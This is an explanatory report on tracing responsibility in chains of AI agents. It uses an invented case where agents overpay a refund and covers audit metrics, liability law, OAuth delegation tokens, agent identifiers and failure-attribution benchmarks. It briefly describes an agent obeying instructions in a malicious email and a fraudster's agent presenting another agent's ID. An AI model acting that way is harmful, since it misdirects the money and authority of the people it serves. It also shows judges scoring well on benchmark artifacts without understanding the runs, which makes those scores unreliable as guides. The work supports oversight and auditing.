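Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a record supports attribution. Both use an action's responsibility chain, which runs from the executor (whoever carried out the action) back to the person who began the task. For each action, an auditor counts how much of this chain they can recover from the record, starting from the executor and stopping at the first gap.

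- Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain the auditor can recover.
- Attribution chain depth is the average length of the part recovered.

As formulas, where n is the number of relevant actions:

`completeness = (actions with the whole chain recovered) / n`

`depth = (sum of the recovered lengths) / n`

Here is an invented log of five actions from the refund. D's log lists B as the caller but not which of B's tasks the question belonged to. E's company started a new trace, and its log has only the shared key to identify the client.

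| Action | True chain | Part recovered | True length | Recovered length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A instructs B | A, customer | A, customer | 2 | 2 |
| C looks up order 881 | C, B, A, customer | C, B, A, customer | 4 | 4 |
| D looks up the refund rule | D, B, A, customer | D, B | 4 | 2 |
| E sends the payment | E, B, A, customer | E | 4 | 1 |
| A reports the refund to the customer | A, customer | A, customer | 2 | 2 |

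The record recovers three of the five chains in full, so completeness is 3/5, or 60%. Depth is (2 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 2.2. The true chains average 3.2 links, so the record is missing about one link per action.

The averages weight every action equally, so they don't show that the payment has the worst record of all. If the shop recovered the payment's full chain but lost the customer from one of A's chains, completeness would still be 60%. It would be better for an auditor to report payments separately.

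Depth should also be reported alongside the true chain length. A single agent with perfect records would score 2.0, lower than this patchy log, because its chains have only two links, the agent and its user. Calculating completeness also requires knowing the true chains, which is easy in a test, but in a real investigation the missing links may be unknown.

The count stops at the first break, so some useful evidence doesn't increase it. If E's log contained the customer's name, an investigator would know both ends of the payment's chain, but the recovered length would stay at 1 until someone found B.

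Like the trace tree, the payment's chain leaves out B's reliance on C and D. When several components jointly cause an outcome, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph that has an arrow wherever one component's output influenced another's action. The refund's graph would have arrows from A, C and D to B, and from B to E. They don't give a formula for scoring a partly recovered graph.

Evidence from working software suggests that long chains are hard to record. Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run, records the immediate executor and the session, but not the whole chain of agents behind them. Some of the researchers who examined Aegis also built it.

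### Many hands

Political theorists encountered this problem in governments long before software developers did. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named it the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole. Thompson argues that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to judge each person by what they caused and whether they acted willingly.

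*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* claims that human organizations have a chain of command that settles who is ultimately responsible, while systems of agents have none, but this contrast is probably too sharp. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that doing so often cuts short the search for others who were at fault.

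In the same article, Thompson offers two ways to find responsible individuals, one of which is to describe the failure more narrowly. It may be impossible to name the person who caused a huge oil spill, but easier to name those who skipped a usual safety precaution. For the refund, "nobody required the customer's figure to reach the payment agent" is a more useful description than "the shop lost £360".

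The other is to accept ignorance as an excuse less often. A manager can be held responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it exactly, if it is of a common kind that any competent manager would expect. No one could have predicted the mistake with this kettle, but a shop that lets agents summarize requests for one another should expect them to drop details.

These methods have a limit, because the harm can be greater than the sum of the individuals' faults. Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the organization's design from then on. If they neglect it, everyone will know whom to blame for the next failure, even if many people contributed to it. He concedes that this adds more people, though with more precise duties.

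Reform requires investigating who did what. Thompson criticizes the official commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, for declining to judge individuals. Its report used phrases such as "information was not shared", which gave reformers no idea whose job to change. An incident report that blames "lost context" between agents has the same weakness.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) consider it too hasty to conclude that joint action leaves no individual responsible. In related work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The refund looks more like fragmented responsibility, since one person may have written A's instructions without requiring it to pass on the sum, while another gave every agent the same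 key.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) raises a different problem, which can arise with one machine and one owner. Normally the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Both rules assume that the responsible person has control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action.

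A machine that learns while it works can break that assumption. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The elevator has changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic, so its manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Matthias calls it a "responsibility gap" when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to be justly held responsible for them.

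The argument applies only partly to the refund, because Matthias relies mainly on machines that keep learning in use, and the model inside an agent usually stays the same while it works. But the model's output depends on the text it reads, and in a chain much of that text comes from other agents. The shop's developers could not have predicted B's exact instruction to E, even if B had not changed since they tested it.

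They did, however, control the arrangement. Someone at the shop chose to share one key, let B set the sum, and put no cap on refunds. If they also chose not to keep the text of instructions, they can hardly claim later that nobody can tell what went wrong. Matthias leaves some room for this reply in a footnote, where he allows that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of the dangers, though he adds that a safe alternative may not have existed. That reservation matters much less for a shop that could have asked a manager to approve any refund above £100 than for another of his examples, a vehicle on Mars that nobody on Earth can steer in real time.

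The reply applies only to people who had a real choice. A small shop may have bought its agents as a package that didn't offer separate keys or full logs, in which case the vendor made the important decisions. Requiring a person's approval can also put blame in the wrong place. A clerk who approves 300 refunds a day from a screen that shows only "£400, order 881" can't notice the error. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations where human operators take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. Thompson's overseers avoid this only if they get the information and independence to do the job, as he recommends.

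### Does liability law need new rules?

A court can order a company to pay damages without deciding whether anyone deserves moral blame. But Srinivasan argues that current rules assume a single AI system with an identifiable developer and a person who authorized it to act. She sees problems in three parts of the law when agents from different companies work together.

The component-parts doctrine generally protects the maker of a sound part when someone else builds it into a defective product. Srinivasan objects that the doctrine assumes fixed parts, whereas a coordinator may pick its sub-agents during the task. A court would have to decide whether the coordinator's developer "assembled" a product whose parts the developer never chose. The objection seems sound if B found E in a directory, but it is weaker if the shop's developers connected E themselves.

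Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Srinivasan says the rule applies only if a principal authorized the specific action. That seems too strict, because employers can be liable for acts they never approved, and even some they prohibited. A bigger obstacle to applying the rule to AI agents is that it requires a wrong committed by a person. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that English law, for example, gives AI systems no legal personality, so they can't be liable themselves.

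Srinivasan argues that without a record of each handoff, a plaintiff can't show which agent caused the harm and a court can't divide the fault. An exact division matters less where the law makes joint tortfeasors (parties whose wrongs combine to cause one harm) jointly and severally liable, because the plaintiff may collect the full sum from any one of them. But the plaintiff still has to connect each defendant to the harm, and a court can only order a company to produce logs that it kept.

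#### What AB 316 rules out

California's Assembly Bill 316, codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The change may be modest. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had won with this argument. It cites a case in which Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay a misinformed passenger $812.02.

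Srinivasan complains that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence. On a plain reading, all three do, provided that each developed, modified or used AI that the plaintiff blames. If the shop sued E's company in California, the company couldn't defend itself by claiming that E had acted on its own.

Her account of the defences that remain is better supported. The section lets defendants present evidence on causation, on whether they could have foreseen the harm, and on the comparative fault of others. (Technet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might exclude such evidence.) E's company could argue that B named the sum. If the shop had bought B from a vendor, the vendor could argue that A left out the £40, and both could cite the shop's shared key. The court would need the logs to judge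 these arguments, but AB 316 doesn't require anyone to keep them.

#### The case for existing law

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that courts adapted tort law to harms in cyberspace without replacing it, and sees no reason why they can't do the same for AI. *Liability for AI Agents* uses economic analysis and similarly concludes that AI largely resembles traditional products and needs only targeted changes to existing law. It still counts complexity and opacity among the real difficulties, and opacity is most of the problem in a chain of agents.

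Courts seem to be managing with existing rules so far. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that a July 2026 study of 559 US federal court opinions in which AI played a part in the arguments found that courts relied mainly on existing doctrines. But a victim who can't trace a harm to any company may never sue, so such a study would tend to miss the cases that worry Srinivasan.

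In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on unintended harms from AI. The statement, which doesn't bind courts, concluded that English law can largely handle such harms without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final version expands on non-delegable duties and material contribution, both of which are relevant to chains of agents. A party with a non-delegable duty remains answerable even after handing the work to someone else. Material contribution can let a claimant succeed by proving that a defendant's fault contributed significantly to the harm, even if it was not the only cause. These ideas could help when several parties cause harm together, but the claimant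 still needs evidence of the contribution. Some companies in a chain may also escape liability. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports that the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain.

Kolt (2026) is more doubtful that familiar methods will be enough. He uses the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to identify the problems. But he argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

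#### Requiring a record

Ordinary negligence or contract law could probably deal with the refund dispute if the shop could prove what each agent received and sent. Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a log entry at every handoff, recording which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She also proposes a standard way to verify which developer built each agent.

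Such a log would show that the £40 was already missing from A's instruction to B. But if the shop bought B and then gave it the shared key, the shop, as operator, made the important mistake. The entry should therefore name the operator as well as the developer, along with the permission the agent used and whoever or whatever selected the agent.

Srinivasan calls agent interactions "typically opaque, unlogged", without giving figures, and argues that accountability can't depend on reconstructing them afterwards. Reconstruction largely worked for the Hugging Face investigators, but OpenAI held the transcripts of nearly all the agents involved. A shop and a payments company with separate records may be able to reconstruct far less.

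Third, she proposes that legislators decide in advance how companies share liability. One option is to presume that the coordinator's developer bears primary responsibility unless it can prove otherwise. This could improve records even without a logging requirement, because a developer that might have to pay for other companies' mistakes has good reason to save every instruction. But if the shop built B itself, the presumption would fall on the shop, which would have to prove that someone else was at fault to recover any of the £360.

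## How can a record show on whose authority each agent acted?

Even a perfect trace of the refund shows only that B called E and E then sent £400. The trace header has no field for permission, so the trace would look the same whether a manager had approved the sum or nobody had thought about it. The agents' shared key doesn't show whether anyone approved the refund either, because it permits any payment.

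*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorization, which determines what they may do. The shared key works poorly for both authentication and authorization.

Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve refunds above £100, but its log format has no field for approvals. An auditor can't tell whether anyone broke the rule, because a manager might have approved the £400 refund by phone. Nian and colleagues prove in *Auditable Agents* that one missing field can make a rule undecidable in this way, however many events the log contains.

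### Acting as someone and acting for someone

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a January 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways for one program to use another party's rights. With impersonation, the program receives those rights and the service can't distinguish it from that party. If B impersonated a manager, the payment log would read as if the manager had paid the £400. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and its credential names both the program and the party it acts for.

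The shop's shared key works like impersonation, since any agent that uses it looks like the shop.

### How token exchange builds a chain

The OAuth 2.0 standard lets a person give one program access to their account with another. For example, a scheduling app can read someone's calendar without having their password. An authorization server issues the app an access token, a string that the calendar service accepts as evidence of permission. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which consist of named statements called claims that the issuer usually signs. Token exchange lets a program exchange one token for another that suits the next step.

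In the refund case it could work like this:

1. The customer logs in and asks for £40. A's software sends the authorization server the customer's token and A's own, and requests permission to refund up to £40 on order 881.
2. The server checks both tokens and the shop's rules. It issues a token with the customer as the subject (`sub`) and A as the actor (`act`).
3. A sends this token to B along with its instruction. B's software exchanges it for a new one, which still has the customer as the subject but has B as the current actor, with A nested inside B's entry.
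4. B sends the new token to E with its instruction. E's software makes one more exchange, to get a token for the payment system.

E should then have held something like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "exp": 1790000000,
  "sub": "customer-2207",
  "scope": "refund:order-881:max-GBP-40",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://auth.e-company.example",
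    "sub": "agent-E",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-B",
      "act": {
        "sub": "agent-A"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first three claims are the issuer, the service the token is for, and its expiry time. The outermost `act` is the current actor, and the innermost is the earliest. E's entry has its own issuer because another company runs E, and a name like "agent-E" might not be unique.

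The customer is the subject because the agents are working on the customer's request, but customers can't authorize payments from the shop's money. The shop grants that authority through its server, which sets the scope.

This arrangement would have helped because the software passes the limit along in the token, regardless of what the models write. A left the £40 limit out of its message to B, but the payment system would still have received it in the token.

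Two parts of the example go beyond what the standard provides. The standard has no field for an amount. Scopes are strings whose meaning each service defines, so `max-GBP-40` works only if the payment system is built to read it. A 2023 extension, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, lets programs state such details in structured form. The standard also makes the token that identifies the actor optional. Jones and colleagues note that if B's software sends only the token it got from A, delegation is impossible and the result is impersonation. Even when the software sends both tokens, the authorization server may choose whether to issue a token that names both parties.

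### Where the £400 request would have failed

Nothing in the token would have stopped B from writing "refund £400". The request would have failed later, at one of two places.

If E's software had asked the authorization server for a £400 token, the server could have compared that amount with the £40 in the token from B and refused. The shop would have to configure that comparison, because Jones and colleagues leave such rules to each server's policy. If E had instead sent the £400 payment with its £40 token, the payment system would have compared the two amounts and rejected the payment. This second check is more important because it is the last one before the money moves.

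A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total. Under the standard, exchanging a token doesn't use it up unless that type of token is single-use. B could therefore exchange its £40 token ten times, and E could make ten £40 payments, again totalling £400. The payment system needs either a running total for order 881 or single-use tokens.

Cancelling permission is also difficult. An exchange doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one, so if the shop cancels A's token, E's may stay valid until it expires. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the token in one of the standard's examples lasts 60 seconds. But a refund that waits two days for a manager would then need a new token when work resumes.

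Another claim, `may_act`, can restrict who joins the chain by naming a party that may become the actor for the token's subject. If B had found E in a public directory and the shop had never approved E, the server could refuse the exchange because the claim didn't name E.

### How much weight earlier actors carry

Under the standard, a service must base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". In the refund case, the payment system may consider the customer, the scope and E when deciding whether to pay, but not A or B.

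If the shop learns that someone has tampered with B, a payment system that follows the standard can't reject E's request just because B appears in the token's history. The shop has to act earlier, by configuring its authorization server to refuse any exchange in which B would become the current actor.

The nested chain is therefore useful mainly to investigators, and only if someone saves it. If a payment log keeps the amount and time but discards the token's claims, investigators are left with the same gap as before.

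### An audit architecture in draft

A token shows what an agent was allowed to do, but an investigator also needs to know what it did and what the user asked for. In May 2026, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposed a way to record all three. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards. A second version, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), replaced it on September 7. The new version drops "AI" from the title and describes the design as suitable for other complex software too. It is still a work in progress and expires on March 11, 2027.

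The first use it lists is much like the refund case. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault.

In the proposed design, the user's software, the agents and the outside services each record their own behaviour. They pass along a shared audit context, which contains a trace ID, a reference to the previous event, the party that is acting and the party it acts for. W3C's trace context could be the basis, but it would need extra fields for identity, delegation and permission. The records fall into four types:

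- Interaction records hold what people and agents say to each other, including requests, approvals and refusals.
- Action records hold what took effect at a tool or service.
- Delegation records hold who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits.
- Authorization transition records hold changes in permission, such as a first grant, an approval, a cancellation or an expiry.

The table shows one record of each type for the refund, in chronological order. It assumes that the shop issued the £40 grant but that the payment system didn't yet check amounts, so the £400 still went out. All four records have the same trace ID.

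| Field | Interaction | Authorization transition | Delegation | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event ID | int-1 | auth-1 | del-2 | act-1 |
| Previous event | None | int-1 | del-1 (A's handoff to B) | del-2 |
| Time | 0.0 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Recorded by | The shop's chat software | The authorization server | B's software | The payment system |
| Parties | Customer to A | The shop, for A | B to E | E, on behalf of the customer |
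| Content | A request for £40 back on one damaged kettle | From no permission to refunds of up to £40 on order 881 | Authority to refund up to £40 on order 881, for 60 seconds | A payment of £400 on order 881 |

An auditor can now compare the payment with the limit in force at the time and see that the payment was £360 too high. D's "refund allowed" would be a second interaction record. It answered B's question, and D had no power to grant anything.

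The transition records matter most when permission changes during the work. If a manager approved £400 one minute after the payment, a log that kept only the latest permission would make the payment look proper. If the log keeps every change in order, an auditor can work out what E was allowed to do at 5.0 seconds, provided the clocks agree well enough.

Kühlewind and Birkholz intend the records for use after the event and leave live enforcement out of scope. Many details remain open. The field names in their examples are placeholders, and they give samples of only three of the four record types, so the interaction record above is based on their written description. One sample token has an agent as its subject, although the text specifies the user. The draft also describes two versions of the delegation chain, one inside the token and a simpler one in the audit context, and leaves a rule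 for reconciling the two to future work.

The IETF hasn't adopted the project. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a meeting to form a working group, arguing that existing logs and authorization systems can't be combined across companies to show who started an action and under what authority. The IETF declined the request on July 6, two months before the new version appeared.

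### Agent identifiers and authenticated delegation

All these records need a reliable way to name an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, along with an "agent card" containing more information. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the idea for single instances, which are roughly individual chat sessions. They argue that existing identifiers are too coarse, because a user account can't distinguish between one user's sessions, and an access token for one service doesn't identify the session at another.

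An agent's ID can include an identifier and attributes such as its safety tests, its earlier incidents or the instances that created it. Recording the instances that created each agent could help link the agents' actions into one session. If a coordinator starts 40 sub-agents, each sub-agent's ID could point back to the coordinator, even if the sub-agents later act on different services.

An ID helps only if it belongs to the agent that presents it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: changing an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong instance. In the refund case, a fraudster's agent might present B's real ID to E and order a payment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now,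 mainly where agents handle money or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services.

South and colleagues build on such IDs so that an outside party could also verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action. Their proposed credential combines the agent's ID with information about the user and the permissions the user has delegated. It extends OAuth 2.0 and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, so services could keep much of their existing software.

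In one of their examples, a user who wants an agent to buy a flight could paste a credit card number into the prompt and ask the agent to stay within a budget, but then staying within it depends on the model's behaviour. They prefer to keep the card with the booking service, which can enforce a spending limit. The credential can also describe what an agent can't do. In another example, a medical portal gives a text-only agent a patient's records, including a video it can't process, and a doctor overlooks the standard warning that the agent didn't use everything. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

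An ID alone would probably not have stopped the £400 payment, because E and B were the agents they appeared to be. The ID would have helped the shop find the run of B that chose the amount. South and colleagues' credential could have blocked the payment, but only if someone had recorded the £40 in it.

### What companies use in 2026

These designs go well beyond what is in use. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, no production-ready standard traces a chain of several agents back to the original person in a way that every service along the chain can verify. No widely deployed token format carries a cryptographically verifiable delegation chain either.

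OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to give consent and that permission passes only once, from one program to one service. Companies that apply it unchanged to agents therefore tend to let the agent reuse the user's token, which is impersonation, or give it a broad permanent key, as the refund shop did. Some software keeps the real key in a vault and gives the agent only a reference to it. This makes the key harder to steal, but the record wouldn't show that B told E what to pay.

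Token exchange has been available since 2020, but the gap remains. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard permits nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or checking the chain. Two companies could both follow the standard while one drops A from the history. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, or to mark which of them are AI agents. Both are Internet-Drafts that propose remedies. A company that runs all its agents behind one authorization server could probably use nested actors already, but extending the chain to E's company is harder.

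### Where the approach falls short

#### Every company has to take part

The history is complete only if every company in the chain adds its entry and keeps the earlier ones. If a chain has four companies and each independently has an 80% chance of doing this, the history will be complete about 41% of the time (0.8^4). Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened or operators who all collude.

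The spending limit is less fragile than the history. It works as long as the authorization server issues the right token and the payment system checks it. If B's software recorded nothing, the shop would lose part of the history, but the payment system could still reject a request for £400.

#### Permission does not prove intent

A valid token shows that a server granted a permission, not that the customer wanted the result. If A misread "I'd like £40 back" as £400 when turning it into a scope, every later check would pass and the records would agree with one another. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the user's intent in a verifiable form, such as an approval or a signed grant. For the refund, the customer's click on a "Request £40" button would be better evidence than A's interpretation of a sentence.

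An agent can also misuse a permission without exceeding it. If B followed instructions in a malicious email and sent the £40 to a stranger's account, the token would still be valid for that payment unless its scope also named the recipient. Nian and colleagues similarly argue that authenticated delegation establishes who may act but leaves largely open who caused the outcome.

#### Broad grants make the chain uninformative

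If the shop gave its agents the scope "payments", E's token would list the customer, A, B and E correctly and would still allow the £400. An auditor could see who passed on the authority, but not whether anyone meant it to cover this sum.

Grants can also become broader than anyone intended. In token exchange, each of a token's scopes applies to each of its services. If one token has the scopes "read" and "write" for both the order database and the payment system, it grants four rights, although C needs only to read orders. Narrow grants avoid this, but they take more work to define and cause more refusals, so busy developers have a reason to request broader ones.

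#### Named chains reveal relationships

E's company needs to know that it is allowed to pay £40. With the token above, it also learns the customer's account number and which agents the shop uses. If the shop bought B from a competitor of E's company, E's company can find out about that business. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the audit context can also reveal the rough size and structure of the work, and that a shared identifier lets others follow a user's activity across services.

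Jones and colleagues advise including as little data as necessary and allow a pseudonym for the user. Prasad and colleagues propose versions of the chain that disclose only part of it, or only the current actor. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company replace the chain with a meaningless code before sending it outside, and keep the list that links the code to the chain. If the shop did this, E's company would see the code, its own agent and the £40 limit. If the customer later disputed a payment, E's company would have to ask the shop who had authorised it, and the shop might be the other party to the dispute.

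## Can the agent that caused a failure be found from the record?

A delegation record can show that nobody authorized £400, but the shop also needs to know which part of its system to repair. Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step at which a run went decisively wrong. A step is one action in the record, such as a message or a tool call. A developer can find both by hand for one refund, but would rather have a language model read the records of thousands of failed runs. Most research on failure attribution measures how well such a model, called a judge, identifies the agent and the step.

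### When a step counts as decisive

The usual test imagines a correction. Take a failed run, replace one agent's action with a correct one, and let the run continue from there. If it now succeeds, that step was decisive. Write F(R) = 1 if run R fails and 0 if it succeeds:

`step t is decisive if F(R) = 1 and F(R with step t corrected) = 0`

Several steps in the refund could pass this test.

| Correction | What would probably have followed |
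| --- | --- |
| A tells B to refund £40 | B orders £40 |
| B asks A for the sum before ordering the payment | A answers £40, and B orders that |
| D answers "allowed, up to the price of one kettle" | B works out £40 from C's total |
| E asks B what the £400 is for | B may notice that its instruction named one kettle |

Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing one step, and the rules they use can blame different agents for the same refund. In Who&When, a set of failed runs from 2025 that many later studies use, the label marks the first decisive error, which for the refund would be A's instruction. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the point where failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake but missed it, the paper blames that agent, because the run could still have recovered until then. If the shop had told D to check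 amounts, that agent would be D. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) looks for the earliest database change that makes the right result impossible to reach, which here is E's payment.

A judge that follows a different rule from the labellers can score badly even if it reads the run well. Naagarajan and Streif tested a judge on airline customer-service runs by two Llama models. When an agent had simply given up, the researchers labelled the step where it did so. The judge scored 41% on the smaller model's runs and 5% on the larger model's. After they told it about this rule, it scored 85% and 31%.

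The most common failure in their data was giving up, which usually leaves the goal reachable. Replaying the runs revealed a point of no return in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). The share varies a lot with the agent and the task, and reached 87.4% in a set of telecom support runs. Other records have too many candidate causes. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 records that Naagarajan and Streif also examined, 81.1% contain more than one annotated error, and the average is about four errors per record.

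### Who&When and three ways to judge a run

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Software assembled the team in 126 of the runs, and people designed it in the other 58. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), all the agents used GPT-4o.

Researchers usually ask a judge to find them in one of three ways, which the watermark test described earlier also used:

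- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops when it thinks the decisive error has occurred.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

Step-by-step judging and binary search are less reliable on long logs because they can't recover from an early mistake. Suppose a step-by-step judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps. It has an 83% chance of reaching an error at step 10 without a false alarm (0.98^9), but only a 30% chance if the error is at step 60 (0.98^59). A binary search through 120 steps takes about seven decisions, and a judge that gets each one right 90% of the time will get all seven right only 48% of the time.

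The best step accuracies in the original study were 25.5% for the automatically assembled teams and 8.8% for the designed ones. Judges find the agent more often than the step, partly because a run has far fewer agents than steps. *DeFA* (2026) pools both groups and reports three sets of results for the step-by-step method. The judge named the right agent in 41% to 47% of runs and the right step in 22% to 27%. In about 60% of runs, the step it chose was within three steps of the labeled one, which would be useful to a developer who reads the surrounding steps anyway.

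Some of the errors come from the data. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the runs, developers could not reliably attribute the failure using these logs. The refund would be such a case if an investigator could see that E had paid £400 but not that B had told it to.

### Accuracy in 2026

Published step accuracy on Who&When has at least doubled since the original study.

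| Type of team | Runs | Best in the original study | Best that Naagarajan and Streif list in October 2026 | Best simple rule that ignores the content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatically assembled | 126 | 25.5% | 52% | 16%, by always naming the first step |
| Designed by people | 58 | 8.8% | 28% | 12%, by always naming the last step |

The last column is there because the labelled step often falls in a predictable place. In the retail runs that Naagarajan and Streif collected themselves, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time. Such rules do much worse on Who&When, so the best published systems clearly gain something from reading the log. But the original study's 8.8% was below the score from always naming the last step. The sample is also small. A score of 28% on 58 runs is about 16 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 40%.

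Narrowing the search first can raise the scores. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) have the judge find the part of the run that contains the failure and then look for the step within it. They report gains of up to 24.27% in step accuracy on Who&When.

Chen and colleagues tried to improve the record instead. They collected 220 failures from three systems, saved every agent's inputs as well as its outputs, and kept the software so that others could rerun it. The judge received the correct answer to the task in all the results below.

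| How the judge worked | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| As an agent that searches the record with tools | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| As above, then reruns from the suspected steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Removing the agents' inputs and the description of the system lowered the searching judge's step accuracy from 30% to 17% and its agent accuracy from 66% to 54%. A fuller record helped much more than reruns, which led the judge to the correct step in only about seven more of the 220 failures. Even with everything available, the judge named the wrong step two times out of three.

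### Tests with planted errors

Labelling runs by hand is slow. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failed runs whose labels come from planted errors. It replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, made one agent commit an error, and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure, so the location of the decisive error is known in each run.

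Judges can score very high on this set. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because judges have nearly reached the maximum score on them. However, Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that a judge may be able to find a planted error without understanding the run.

Xu and Gao examined 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. A simple classifier that counted words in each step separately found the planted error in every run, while GPT-4.1, reading whole runs, found it in 58.8%. Planting the errors had also left a more obvious clue, because the agent's written reasoning stopped after the error in all but one run. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored 99.7% to 100%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of judges without that training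 fell by at most 9.

Another set, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with failures that agents produced on their own, which shows how much this matters for choosing a judge.

| Judge | 108 planted errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word classifier that sees only the current step | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

A developer who looked only at the last column would think the two were equally good, but would want GPT-4.1 for real failures. (The planted and natural failures also came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap.)

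The scoring formula can also mislead. Aegis (unrelated to the tool-call checker mentioned earlier) is a set of conversations in which several agents may be at fault. Under a formula that gives partial credit, Xu and Gao scored 49.2% on it by blaming every agent every time, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When an answer had to name exactly the right agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

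### What goes wrong between agents

Knowing the common kinds of failure helps a developer decide where to look. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with six expert annotators to study seven popular systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. Their collection has 1,642 records. The annotators' agreement was 0.88 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that applied the same types reached 0.77.

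Cemri and colleagues class about 32% of the failures as problems between agents. One type is failing to ask for clarification, as B did when it picked a sum without checking with A. The group also includes cases where an agent's action doesn't match its own reasoning, which can happen without a second agent, so the share that arises strictly between agents is probably lower. Most of the other failures concern how people designed the system or how its agents checked the result. Better messages between agents would therefore not prevent most failures in a shop with a similar mix.

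Knowing the type of a failure does not by itself identify its cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one run because causes can interact. The refund would need at least two labels, one for A's missing sum and one for B's guess.

### Changing one step and running on

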